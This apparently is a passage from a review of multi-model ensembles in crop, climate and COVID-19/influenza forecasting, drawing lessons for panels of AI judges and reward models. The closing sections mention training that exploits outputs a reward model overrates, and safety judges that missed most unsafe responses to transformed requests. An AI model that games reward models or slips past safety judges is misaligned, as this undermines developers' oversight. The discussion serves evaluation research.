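The researchers took the median of the models' predictions and calculated its relative error:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{100\%}{\bar O}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(P_i - O_i)^2}$$

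Here $O_i$ is a measured average, $P_i$ is the ensemble's prediction of it, and $\bar O$ is the mean of the measurements. The table shows the results for yields.

| Output | Stage 1 (blind) | Stage 3 | Stage 5 (full calibration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat grain | 34% | 6.4% | under 5% |
| Maize grain | 31% | 5.8% | under 5% |
| Rice grain | 45% | 5.5% | under 5% |
| Grassland growth | 44% | 27% | 46% |

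Ehrhardt and colleagues summarise the grain results as a fall from 36% to 4% on average. Nearly all of that fall had happened by stage 3, when the organisers gave the teams the observed grain yields. The 4% therefore measures how well the teams could fit yields they had already seen, not how well the ensemble would predict a new field.

The blind figures of 31% to 45% are much better evidence about new fields. For wheat and maize, the blind error was about three times the standard deviation of the measurements. Ehrhardt and colleagues attribute this error partly to their strict first stage, which supplied only sowing and harvest dates. Earlier intercomparisons also gave flowering dates, and one had a blind error of 23% for wheat. Some of the improvement at stage 3 may therefore have come from knowing when the crops developed, which would also help with a field whose yield was unknown. The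 organisers released the development dates and the yields together, so nobody can separate the two effects.

For grassland growth, the paper's abstract reports the fall in error from 44% to 27%, but the error rose again to 46% at stage 5, when the teams first had the measurements they were trying to match. At every stage, the models' median was too high at the American site and too low at the British one. Ehrhardt and colleagues suggest that the models and the measurements partly described different things. The models counted all growth above ground, while the field workers measured only what stood above the cutting height, which differed between sites. Most models also ignored trampling and the uneven effects of dung and urine.

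Calibration did little to reduce the error for nitrous oxide. The median's error stayed between 42% and 47% for wheat and between 50% and 55% for maize through all five stages, and ranged from 67% to 96% for grassland. For rice, it fell from 32% to 3% at stage 4, then rose to 18% at stage 5, but the paper's discussion gives the stage 4 figure as 24%. Rice grew at only one site, so its error apparently depends on a single average and can vary widely.

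The paper also reports a more favorable measure of the emissions results, which counts an estimate as plausible if it lies within one standard deviation of the measured mean. By this measure, 96% of the individual models' blind estimates for grassland were plausible. But emissions varied so much from day to day that the standard deviation was between 101% and 186% of the mean at the three grassland sites with chamber measurements, so even a prediction of zero emissions would have counted as plausible at all three.

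### Whether three models were enough

Running 24 models takes a lot of work, so Ehrhardt and colleagues also tried ensembles of three. For each crop and for grassland, they added up each model's relative errors for yield and emissions across the sites, picked the three models with the lowest totals, and took the median of their predictions. The table shows the number of sites where the blind predictions were plausible for both yield and emissions. A yield prediction was plausible if it fell within two standard deviations of the measured mean.

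| | Best three models | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Maize | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Rice | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Grassland | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The paper concludes that a small ensemble can perform as well as the full one or better. However, the researchers chose the three models using the same measurements they then scored them on, so the comparison contains selection error. The small ensembles gained only two sites, both in cases where the researchers had chosen the models using very few sites, with just one for rice. About a quarter of the models had predicted the rice yield plausibly, so picking the three that came closest overall makes a plausible median very likely, whether or not those models would do well in another field.

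The chosen models also differed between crops and between cropland and grassland. This may mean that different models suit different plants, but the same differences would also appear if much of the ranking were due to chance.

The three-model ensembles ranked the crops and sites fairly well by emissions per kilogram of grain. The rank correlation with the measurements was 0.72 for the blind models and 0.93 at stage 5, after the teams had seen both quantities. The blind result is encouraging for anyone who only needs to know which cropping system pollutes less, though selection error affects it too.

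For wheat, the researchers could have avoided this by leaving out one site at a time. The same test would have been very noisy for maize, which had only three sites with both kinds of data, and it was impossible for rice.

### Wheat growth that modellers had not seen

*Multimodel ensembles of wheat growth* (Martre, Wallach and colleagues, 2014) provides a cleaner test. It compares 27 wheat models on one season at each of four sites, in the Netherlands, Argentina, India and Australia. The modellers received the dates of flowering and maturity so that errors in timing would not obscure the other results. They saw the growth data only after finishing their simulations, and nobody had used these experiments to develop or calibrate any of the models.

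The relative error for grain yield ranged from 8% to 73% and averaged 29%. The table compares the three best models for yield with the ensemble. Leaf area is in square metres of leaf per square metre of ground, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| | Grain yield (t/ha) | Leaf area | Harvest index | Grain protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of all models | 1.25 | 1.90 | 8.5 | 3.93 |
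| Best model for yield | 0.42 | 2.31 | 20.0 | 6.91 |
| Second best | 0.56 | 1.24 | 7.2 | 2.75 |
| Third best | 0.63 | 1.75 | 3.8 | 2.13 |
| Ensemble median | 0.41 | 1.20 | 2.8 | 1.57 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.49 | 1.29 | 2.2 | 2.32 |

The best single model for yield was among the worst at nearly everything else. It simulated wheat intercepting 83%, 74% and 51% of the sunlight around flowering in Argentina, India and the Netherlands, although the measured leaf area implied about 93% at all three sites. A harvest index 19% to 93% higher than the measured one offset this error. In the Netherlands, the simulated index reached 69%, above the theoretical maximum for wheat of about 64%. The second-best model was also accurate because its errors cancelled out, though it did better on the other measures.

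A model's error for yield correlated strongly with its error for total biomass, but most other pairs of errors showed little correlation. A researcher who picked a model by its yields alone could easily have chosen one whose yields were accurate only because other errors cancelled out. Martre and colleagues say it is unclear whether the errors would still cancel out across a wide range of environments.

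The ensemble median had the lowest absolute error for yield, but only by 0.01 tonnes per hectare, and on only four harvests. By relative error, it ranked fourth. Its main advantage was that it did well across many variables. The researchers ranked every model on ten variables and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. The ensemble median scored 37, the ensemble mean 45, and the best individual model 53. Someone who needs several outputs, or who doesn't know which model will do best, therefore has a good reason to use the median.

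Martre and colleagues also calculated how the error of the ensemble's mean depends on the number of models, $M$, if they are a random draw from a larger pool:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(y_i - \mu_i)^2 + \frac{v_i}{M}\right]$$

For measurement $i$ out of $N$, $y_i$ is the correct value, $\mu_i$ is the average prediction of all possible models, and $v_i$ is the variance of their predictions. Adding models shrinks only the second term. The first term is the error that remains after the models' individual differences average out.

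For grain yield, the mean of the 27 models had a published error of 0.49 tonnes per hectare, so the first term is roughly 0.49², or 0.24. The squared error of a typical single model was 1.25², or 1.56, which leaves about 1.32 for the variance. The error should then be about 0.82 tonnes per hectare for the mean of three models, 0.61 for ten and 0.54 for 27. This agrees with the paper's finding that the error barely falls beyond ten models, and adding more models would never bring it below 0.49.

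The first term could be much larger in another climate, and this would not show in the models' predictions. Martre and colleagues call it an open question whether the ensemble would still outperform individual models under climate change.

### Predicting new fields after calibration

Martre and colleagues gave the modellers the wheat's flowering dates, which a forecaster would have to predict. In two other tests, calibrated models had to predict such dates for sites and years that the modellers had not seen. In *Multi-model evaluation of phenology prediction for wheat in Australia*, the predicted dates of three growth stages were wrong by 9 days on average, and the modelling groups' average errors ranged from 6 to 20 days. The mean and median of all the groups' predictions were nearly as accurate as the best group's predictions.

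About a third of the groups did no better than a simple rule that assumes each stage of development takes a fixed sum of daily temperatures. If a stage takes 1,000 degree-days, it lasts 100 days at 10 °C and 50 days at 20 °C. A complicated model that cannot beat this rule does not improve predictions of dates, however well it fitted the calibration data.

The other test was more favourable. Wallach (2021) found errors of about 3 days for the best groups and for the mean and median, which is close to the measurement error. Almost every model beat simple rules. In both tests, the calibration and test fields came from the same population, so the results are good evidence that calibration can carry over to new fields of a familiar kind, but little evidence about distribution shift.

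### The influence of the modeller

The accuracy of a prediction also depends on who runs the model. Wallach found important differences between groups using the same model structure. Stöckle and Kemanian describe a similar result for 27 wheat models tested on French field trials. Calibration partly compensated for differences between the models, but different ways of calibrating produced different errors in models that were otherwise alike.

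Albanito and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 20 modellers from the five-stage study about their methods. In the first two stages, the modellers relied on their experience and their expectations of the results. From stage 3 on, most adjusted parameters by trial and error. Only one consistently used Bayesian calibration, a formal method that updates a range of plausible parameter values as data arrive.

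When the participants compared the importance of the inputs, they attributed 67% of the total to the stage 1 data and 6% to the stage 3 data, although stage 3 included the yields and development dates that coincided with the steep fall in grain error. Stage 3's share was low partly because more than half of the inputs arrived in stage 1. APSIM users favoured data on yields and plant growth, while DayCent users favoured data on greenhouse gases. Even people who used the same model disagreed about which measurements mattered.

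Albanito and colleagues conclude that releasing more data did not clearly reduce the ensemble's uncertainty, and suggest that the gradual release made the modellers' decisions less consistent. The conclusion fits the results for grassland and nitrous oxide but not those for grain, where the median's error clearly fell. The suggestion about consistency is plausible but hard to verify, because the survey took place after the modelling and there was no comparison group that received all the data at once.

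If results depend this much on who runs the model, an ensemble might get enough variety from one model run by several groups. *Parameterization-induced uncertainties and impacts of crop management harmonization* (Folberth, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) examined five global maize simulations that all used a model called EPIC. The groups had made different assumptions about soils, fertiliser, water and crop varieties, and these strongly affected the simulated yields. One group had taken some of its parameters from work in West Africa, while another had mostly applied its version to intensive farming in places such as the European Union and China.

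Even so, the five EPIC versions generally differed less from one another than from simulations built on other models, and adding models with a different structure improved the ensemble's mean more. Reward models showed a similar result: ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

### Agreement in a changed climate

Calibrated crop models can agree closely under current conditions and then diverge when the climate changes. In a comparison of 23 maize models that Stöckle and Kemanian review, the range containing the middle half of the yield predictions was 2 to 4 tonnes per hectare wide when the modellers had little information about a site, and about 1 tonne wide when they had a lot. In the large comparisons of wheat, maize and rice models, the spread grew again as temperature and carbon dioxide moved away from current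 levels. This spread contributed more to the uncertainty about future yields than the differences between climate models did.

Rodríguez, Ruiz-Ramos and colleagues (2019), in *Implications of crop model ensemble size and composition for estimates of adaptation*, studied how this affects practical advice. They used 17 simulations of wheat at Lleida in north-eastern Spain, produced by different groups with 14 models. Every group had calibrated its model on field experiments from two growing seasons, and all 17 calibrations were rated "good". The groups then ran their models in 72 altered climates, from 1 °C cooler to 7 °C warmer and from 40% less rain to 30% more.

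The researchers wanted to know whether farmers would benefit from changes such as sowing earlier, switching from winter to spring wheat, or irrigating once at flowering. They calculated the median of each of the 131,071 possible subsets of the 17 models, rather than relying on the median of the full ensemble. The medians of small subsets often varied widely, so the advice could depend on which models were included.

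Their index of agreement starts from the smallest size, $S$, at which every possible subset supports the recommendation. For an ensemble of $N$ members, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{N + 1 - S + a}{N}$$

where $a$ is an adjustment between 0 and 1 that is larger when the smaller subsets mostly support the recommendation too. The index is 1 if every single member supports the recommendation, and 0 if the full ensemble's median doesn't.

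Suppose 11 models simulate a new wheat variety. Six predict a 10% gain and five predict a 10% loss. The median of all 11 is a 10% gain, which would support recommending the variety. Removing any one of the six drops the median to zero, so only the full ensemble supports the recommendation, and the index is about 0.1. Of the 165 possible three-model ensembles, 70 have a median loss of 10%, which would count against the variety.

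In the real ensemble, agreement was often much stronger. With 2 °C of warming and 10% less rain, all 12 models that simulated irrigation at flowering predicted a higher yield on shallow soil. All but one predicted a gain from switching to spring wheat without irrigation, and the median gain was about 15%. The models agreed more on whether a change would help than on how much, and they agreed less on whether the gain would exceed 10% than on whether there would be any gain.

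The index mostly narrowed the range of climates in which a recommendation held, but it also removed some recommendations. An earlier analysis of the same simulations, which used only the full ensemble's median, had recommended irrigated spring wheat with a shorter growing season to restore yields to their present level. Rodríguez and colleagues withdrew this recommendation because too many subsets contradicted it.

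Testing every subset is a good way to find recommendations that depend on a few models. It cannot show that the other recommendations are right, because the index can also be 1 when every model underestimates the damage from heat. Rodríguez and colleagues state that the index is not a probability and cannot detect dependence between models.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that two groups running the same model could disagree more than groups running unrelated ones. They observed this in particular cases at one site, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the general tendency that Folberth and colleagues described in global simulations. Neither study supports counting each group as a separate source of evidence, because a large difference between two predictions doesn't mean that their errors are independent.

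### Testing improved models in hot fields

Modellers can't measure a future climate, but they can test their models against data from places that are already hot. Maiorano, Martre and Asseng (2017), in *Crop model improvement reduces the uncertainty of the response to temperature*, did this to find out whether better models make a large ensemble unnecessary. Groups used detailed data from an experiment that grew wheat in hot conditions to improve 15 wheat models, by re-estimating parameters, by adding or changing the effects of heat stress, or both. They then compared the predictions of the old and new versions with results from independent trials in a worldwide network of wheat fields.

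The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the models' yield predictions narrowed by 39% on the data used to improve the models. On the independent trials, it narrowed by 26% for crops grown at average temperatures above 24 °C. The ensemble mean also became more accurate, so the models had not simply become more alike. Its squared error fell by 37%, which is a reduction of about 21% in the error itself.

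Maiorano and colleagues estimate that half as many models would be needed after improvement to reach their benchmark, the level of variation found in field experiments. Simple arithmetic supports this, since a 27% fall in spread leaves about 53% of the variance (0.73² ≈ 0.53), so about 53% as many improved models would give an equally stable mean.

The number of models has no effect on the errors they share, so a mean from fewer models can be as stable without being as accurate. Fewer models were also enough only after all of them had been improved. These trials did not test selection, such as dropping the worst-fitting half of the unimproved models.

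## Comparisons of climate and epidemic models, and what carries over to AI evaluators

Crop modellers can test their models in fields that are already hot, but climate modellers can't observe an Earth that has warmed by 3 °C. They compare their models with past observations, then use them to project the climate of a future with much more greenhouse gas in the air. Weighting the models by their fit to the past assumes that they will respond to future conditions as they did to past ones. Wallach, Mearns and colleagues (2016), in *Lessons from climate modeling on the design and use of ensembles*, point out that nobody can test this assumption. Epidemic forecasters also work under changing conditions, but they find out within weeks whether they were right.

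### Why a count of climate models is misleading

A climate model calculates how air, water and heat move through a grid that covers the planet. The grid is too coarse to represent clouds and other small processes, so modellers approximate them. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) describes how research groups share these approximations, along with literature, evaluation data and even sections of code. For example, the Norwegian model NorESM contains key elements of the American model CESM1.

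The main collection of climate simulations comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). It contains whatever runs institutes had the resources and interest to submit, so it was not designed as a sample of independent estimates. *Selecting a climate model subset to optimise key ensemble properties* (Herger, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2018) used 81 runs from CMIP's fifth phase, which came from only 38 models and 21 institutes. If ten institutes each submit one run and an eleventh submits ten, half the runs come from one institute, and the agreement among those ten is weak evidence that they are right.

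One way to estimate dependence between climate models is to trace shared code. In 2018, Julien Boé counted the components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) that pairs of models shared, and found that even one identical component made their results measurably more alike. This method is hard to apply to a large collection of models because groups don't always publish their code, and a new version number may mean a rewrite at one institute and a minor change at another.

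Other researchers compare the models' outputs. Reto Knutti and colleagues grouped models by their patterns of temperature and rainfall, and the resulting family tree largely matched which models were known to share components. But two models can produce similar outputs without sharing assumptions, either because both are right or because different mechanisms happen to produce the same temperature.

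Correlations between the models' errors avoid part of this problem, since two models that are both right have no errors to share. However, the correlation to expect from independent models depends on what they simulate. Weather is chaotic, so even a perfect model won't reproduce the particular warm and cold years that occurred. Suppose that reality and every model consist of the same underlying trend plus their own random variation, each with variance $v$. A model's error is its own variation minus reality's, which has variance $2v$. Two models' errors share reality's variation, so their covariance is $v$ and their correlation is

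$$\frac{v}{2v} = 0.5$$

Independent models can therefore have an error correlation of 0.5 for year-by-year temperatures. For averages over a long, stable period, the random variation mostly cancels and the expected correlation is close to zero. Putting 0.5 into the Kish formula would make 20 perfectly good models count as only 1.9 independent ones, even though the correlation comes entirely from comparing them all with the same observed temperatures.

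Abramowitz and colleagues recommend, for general use, taking one model from each institute, removing near-copies submitted by different institutes, and adding models from the same institute that really differ. This rule doesn't always improve the fit to past climate. Herger and colleagues found that the mean of one run per institute was often less accurate than the mean of all 81 runs. They suggest that good models tend to have more copies in the collection, so removing copies reduces the weight of the good models.

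### Choosing models by their fit to the past

Herger and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a subset of the 81 runs: picking runs at random, picking the runs that individually matched observations best, and searching for the combination whose mean matched observations best. The observations were average temperature and rainfall over land from 1956 to 2013. There are about 2 × 10²³ possible subsets of 40 runs, so they searched with an optimisation program instead of trying them all.

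Picking the best individual runs worked badly. For temperature, the mean of the top four was less accurate than the top run alone, because several of the top runs came from the same model and had nearly the same regional errors. In some cases, this method did worse than picking runs at random. The optimised subsets for temperature had 6 to 10 runs and 10% to 20% less error than the mean of all 81 runs. Those for rainfall had about 12 runs and about 12% less error.

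These gains are on the same data that Herger and colleagues used to choose the subsets, so they partly reflect selection error. The choice of subset also depended heavily on the observations. Two temperature datasets led to quite different subsets, although they were identical over land and differed only in whether they covered the oceans. According to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, choosing a subset for one variable makes estimates of other variables worse and the range of uncertainty too narrow. Choosing a separate subset for each variable and merging the results avoided both problems.

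### Treating one model's future as reality

The model-as-truth test checks a method for selecting models without needing observations of the future. Researchers treat one model's simulation of the past as if it were the observations. They choose or weight the other models by how well they fit that simulated past, then score them against the same model's simulated future, which they already know. They repeat this with each model as the truth and average the results.

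Herger and colleagues ran the test with one simulation from each of the 21 institutes. Otherwise, the candidates could have included another run of the "true" model. The selection method would have picked it easily and appeared far more successful than it could be with real observations.

Subsets chosen for how well they matched average temperature between 1956 and 2013 were also more accurate than the mean of the other 20 models for 2071–2100, by almost as much as in the earlier period. When the researchers chose subsets by temperature trend instead, the subsets fitted past trends much better than the full ensemble, but this advantage quickly disappeared on trends from 2006 to 2100. Small subsets chosen by trend were also overconfident, because the "true" trend fell outside their predicted range too often.

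The most important result for climate policy was that subsets chosen by past temperatures or past trends predicted the amount of warming from 2006–2035 to 2071–2100 hardly any better than all 20 models together.

A subset of models can predict future temperatures better without predicting warming better. Suppose, for example, that a region's real temperature rises from 14 °C to 17 °C. Model A simulates a rise from 16 °C to 19 °C, and model B a rise from 14 °C to 15.5 °C. B fits the past perfectly, and its error for the future temperature is 1.5 °C, compared with A's 2 °C. But A correctly predicts 3 °C of warming, while B predicts only 1.5 °C. A constant bias affects temperatures in both periods, so fitting the past helps to remove it from predictions of future temperature. It doesn't affect predicted warming, because it cancels out of the difference between the two periods.

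Failing a model-as-truth test is a good reason to reject a selection method, but passing is weaker evidence, because the models may share errors that make them resemble one another more than they resemble the real climate. For example, if every model leaves out the same process, the model used as the truth also lacks it. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore call the test "necessary but not sufficient".

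### Relations that weakened in newer models

An emergent constraint is a relation across many models between something scientists can observe today and something they want to predict. Suppose models with a higher value of some cloud measurement also warm more, and a line fitted through them gives 3 °C of warming at a value of 2 and 3.5 °C at a value of 3. If satellites measure 3 in the real atmosphere, the estimate is 3.5 °C. No model has to be dropped, but the estimate relies on the real climate following the same line as the models.

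Such a line can easily arise by chance. With 20 independent models, a correlation above about 0.44 is significant at the 5% level, so a researcher who checked 100 unrelated quantities would expect about five to pass. If shared code leaves only eight effectively independent models, more than a quarter of unrelated quantities would pass that threshold. A plausible physical mechanism offers some protection, though researchers can think of one after finding the correlation.

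New generations of climate models can test the published constraints, because researchers found most of them in older models. In 2020, Manuel Schlund and colleagues checked 11 constraints on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. All but one relied directly or indirectly on clouds. Nearly all 11 relations were weaker in the sixth phase of CMIP than in the fifth, many much weaker. The ranges they gave for climate sensitivity were also about 50% wider on average.

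Schlund and colleagues thought the relations probably weakened because the newer models represented clouds differently, although some of the original relations may have been flukes. Either explanation is a problem for someone who wants to apply a constraint to the real atmosphere, because a relation that weakens in the next generation of models at least partly reflected how people built the earlier ones.

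### How the COVID-19 Forecast Hub scored its models

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and government teams. It combined them into an ensemble that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its public communications. The teams predicted cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, giving several quantiles instead of a single number. A 90% quantile of 120 deaths, for example, means the team estimated a 90% chance of no more than 120 deaths.

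The Hub's main measure was the weighted interval score. For a predicted quantile $q$ at level $\tau$ and an outcome $y$, the penalty is

$$2\,\big(\mathbb{1}[y \le q] - \tau\big)(q - y)$$

where the bracketed term $\mathbb{1}[y \le q]$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. The score is the average penalty over all the quantiles, so lower is better. If the 90% quantile is 120 and 110 people die, the penalty is 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2. If 130 die, it is 2 × 0.9 × 10 = 18. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than what they believe.

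Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models, including the ensemble, on 79 weeks of death forecasts. They divided each model's score by that of a baseline that centres its forecast on the latest weekly count. The table shows some of the results and the share of outcomes that fell inside each model's 95% intervals.

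| Forecast | Score relative to baseline | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble was only slightly better than the best individual model, but nobody knew in advance which model that would be, and the top models changed between phases of the pandemic. The ensemble ranked in the better half of models for more than 75% of its forecasts, and it was the only model that beat the baseline in every state and territory. But it made the best forecast less often than any other model, as one would expect from a forecast that stays near the middle.

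The ensemble's weaknesses appeared when the epidemic changed direction. Like the individual models, it tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including ones in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside its 95% intervals. In Louisiana and Michigan, at least 95% did, but only because the intervals were very wide.

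According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, in September 2021 the Hub shortened the range of its main ensemble to one week ahead for cases and 14 days for hospital admissions because longer forecasts were unreliable. It kept the longer forecasts in a separate ensemble. This resembles a panel of judges that abstains, except that the Hub relied on observed failures rather than the forecasters' own confidence.

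### Weighting forecasters by their recent record

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether the Hub should favour forecasters that had recently done well. Their untrained ensembles gave every forecaster equal weight. The main trained ensembles took the ten forecasters with the best relative scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave forecaster $m$ a weight proportional to

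$$e^{-\theta\, s_m}$$

where $s_m$ is the forecaster's relative score. The researchers re-estimated $\theta$ every week. If it is 0, all ten get equal weight, and if it is 5, a forecaster with a score of 0.6 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a score of 1.0.

Some submissions contained errors or were distorted by unusual data. In February 2021, for instance, Ohio reported a large batch of old deaths at once, and some models extrapolated the spike. When models were weighted equally, the median was much more robust to such outliers than the mean. The Hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020.

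During development, the trained ensembles forecast both cases and deaths better than the untrained ones. Ray and colleagues then stopped changing their methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Training still improved forecasts of deaths but worsened forecasts of cases.

Deaths follow cases after a delay, so forecasters could use rising case counts to predict a rise in deaths. The same few forecasters did this well throughout, so the trained ensemble could identify them. No early signal was as useful for predicting cases. The forecasters who had recently predicted cases best were often just extending the current trend, a method that fails when the trend changes.

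During the Delta wave in July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub that predicted rapid growth in cases, and it had the best score by a wide margin. The trained ensemble then gave it more weight, but Karlen-pypm kept predicting growth when the wave began to subside, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened with JHUAPL-Bucky during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

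An untrained median protects against one absurd forecast, but for the same reason it ignores a single forecaster who has correctly spotted a turning point. The researchers calculated in hindsight which weights would have worked best each week, and these varied so much that past weights were a poor guide to future ones.

### Influenza and the choice of training method

In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for influenza hospital admissions in the United States over three seasons. They trained six ensembles, each using a weighted median or mean of the forecasts, with weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks. The table shows each ensemble's score relative to an untrained median, so training helped where the number is below 1.

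| Trained ensemble | National, 2022–23 | National, 2023–24 | National, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
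| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

At least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median in every column, but an organiser would have had to know which one to use. The obvious choice is the previous season's winner, and the table allows four tests of that method, two for national forecasts and two for states. In three of the four, the winner had the worst score of the six in the next season. One of those winners had led by a tiny margin, so chance probably played a part, but this is still a discouraging record for choosing a method on past scores.

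Frutos and colleagues conclude that no trained ensemble was consistently better, and suggest keeping the untrained median for now. The case for training is stronger for state forecasts alone, where both ensembles with a two-week window beat the untrained median in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. Three seasons are too few to be confident that this will last.

Weighting models by past performance can also work well in a very unusual season. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S* describes an ensemble weighted this way that ranked second of 29 models in the unusual 2017–18 season and outperformed all its component models. Influenza forecasters had several past seasons to learn from, whereas COVID-19 forecasters had only months of data on a new disease.

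*Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used past influenza and COVID-19 forecasts to study how many models an ensemble needs. It found that reliably good accuracy takes more than three models, and that each further model helps less. That minimum doesn't transfer directly to panels of AI judges, because it depends on how good the models are and how much their errors overlap.

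### What carries over to AI evaluators

The clearest parallel is that language-model judges share training text and methods much as climate models share code, so a panel of judges provides less evidence than the same number of independent judges would. But the climate modellers' rule of one model per institute may work less well for judges, because Kohli's most correlated pairs came from different companies. Measuring how judges' errors correlate on labelled items is therefore better than counting how many companies the judges come from.

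Wrong labels can inflate those correlations, just as random variation in the weather does in climate science. Suppose two judges each give the wrong pass/fail verdict on 10% of items, independently, and 10% of the human labels are also wrong. When a label is wrong, both judges will usually appear to have made the same mistake. Each judge then appears to be wrong on 18% of items and both appear to be wrong on 9%, which gives an error correlation of about 0.39. Kohli measured the same average correlation, but used the majority label of 100 people, which should contain far fewer mistakes than one person's labels. On a validation set with a single label per item, a developer could easily mistake bad labels for dependent judges.

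The problem of selecting on past fit also applies to AI judges. Choosing the judges with the highest individual accuracy can fill a panel with judges that fail on the same items, just as it filled Herger and colleagues' subsets with runs of one model. A developer who wants to measure improvement should also validate judges on differences between systems whose quality is known, rather than on pass rates for a single system. Suppose an old system is right 70% of the time and a new one 80%. Judge A is lenient and passes 80% of the old system's answers and 90% of the new one's, while Judge B passes 70% and 74%. A developer who compared the judges with human pass rates on the old system would choose B, but B measures an improvement of only 4 points, while A correctly measures 10.

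Agreement-on-the-line has the same structure as an emergent constraint. It uses a relation found across many classifiers to estimate their accuracy on new inputs. What happened to the climate constraints is a reason to recheck such a relation whenever evaluators change substantially. The relation had already changed for classifiers fine-tuned from a single pretrained model, where agreement overestimated accuracy.

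Developers could adapt the model-as-truth test to judges when they have no human labels for new inputs. They would treat one judge's verdicts as correct, exclude judges closely related to it, choose or weight the rest by how well they match it on familiar inputs, and score them against it on the new ones. They would repeat this with every judge in turn. If the chosen subset does no better than the full panel, the selection method probably isn't worth using.

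A good result would be much weaker evidence. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, each of seven judges missed at least 86% of the unsafe responses to one kind of transformed request. Treating any one judge's verdicts on those responses as the truth would have made the other six look mostly accurate. Only human labels from the new condition would have revealed the problem, so leaving out one labelled condition at a time is a stronger test.

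Developers can regularly use recent human labels to update how much weight they give each judge. Based on the forecasting results, this should help if the same judges stay good, as happened with forecasts of deaths, but may do harm if the best judge keeps changing, as happened with forecasts of cases. A developer can check which is true of their judges by comparing the rankings from one period with those from the next.

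### What does not carry over

Climate models contain equations for fluid motion and energy conservation that will still hold in 2100. Some of the agreement between models comes from these equations, and Abramowitz and colleagues argue that shared, well-tested physics shouldn't count as dependence. Language-model judges and reward models have no such laws to keep them accurate on unfamiliar responses. The nearest equivalents are programs that check a proof or run tests on code, which exist only for certain tasks.

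Epidemic forecasters also receive the correct answers without having to collect them. Cramer and colleagues could score more than 550,000 predictions because governments published weekly death counts, although officials sometimes revised them later. When a judge approves an essay or a safety classifier passes a response, an error can go unnoticed indefinitely unless the developer pays people to label the new outputs. But the developer can buy those labels now, whereas climate modellers have to wait decades to check a projection for 2100. Evaluators are harder to check than weekly forecasts but much easier to check than climate projections, so developers have less excuse than climate modellers for relying on agreement.

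The largest difference is that training against a reward model favours any output that the reward model overrates, whereas no similar process steers the atmosphere or the virus towards the forecasting models' errors. Forecasts can influence what they predict, as Cramer and colleagues note, because people may stay at home after hearing that a surge is coming. But this feedback doesn't search for the outcomes on which the models are most wrong. Forecast ensembles had trouble at turning points even though nothing was exploiting their weaknesses, so their record is probably too optimistic a guide to panels whose scores are used in training.
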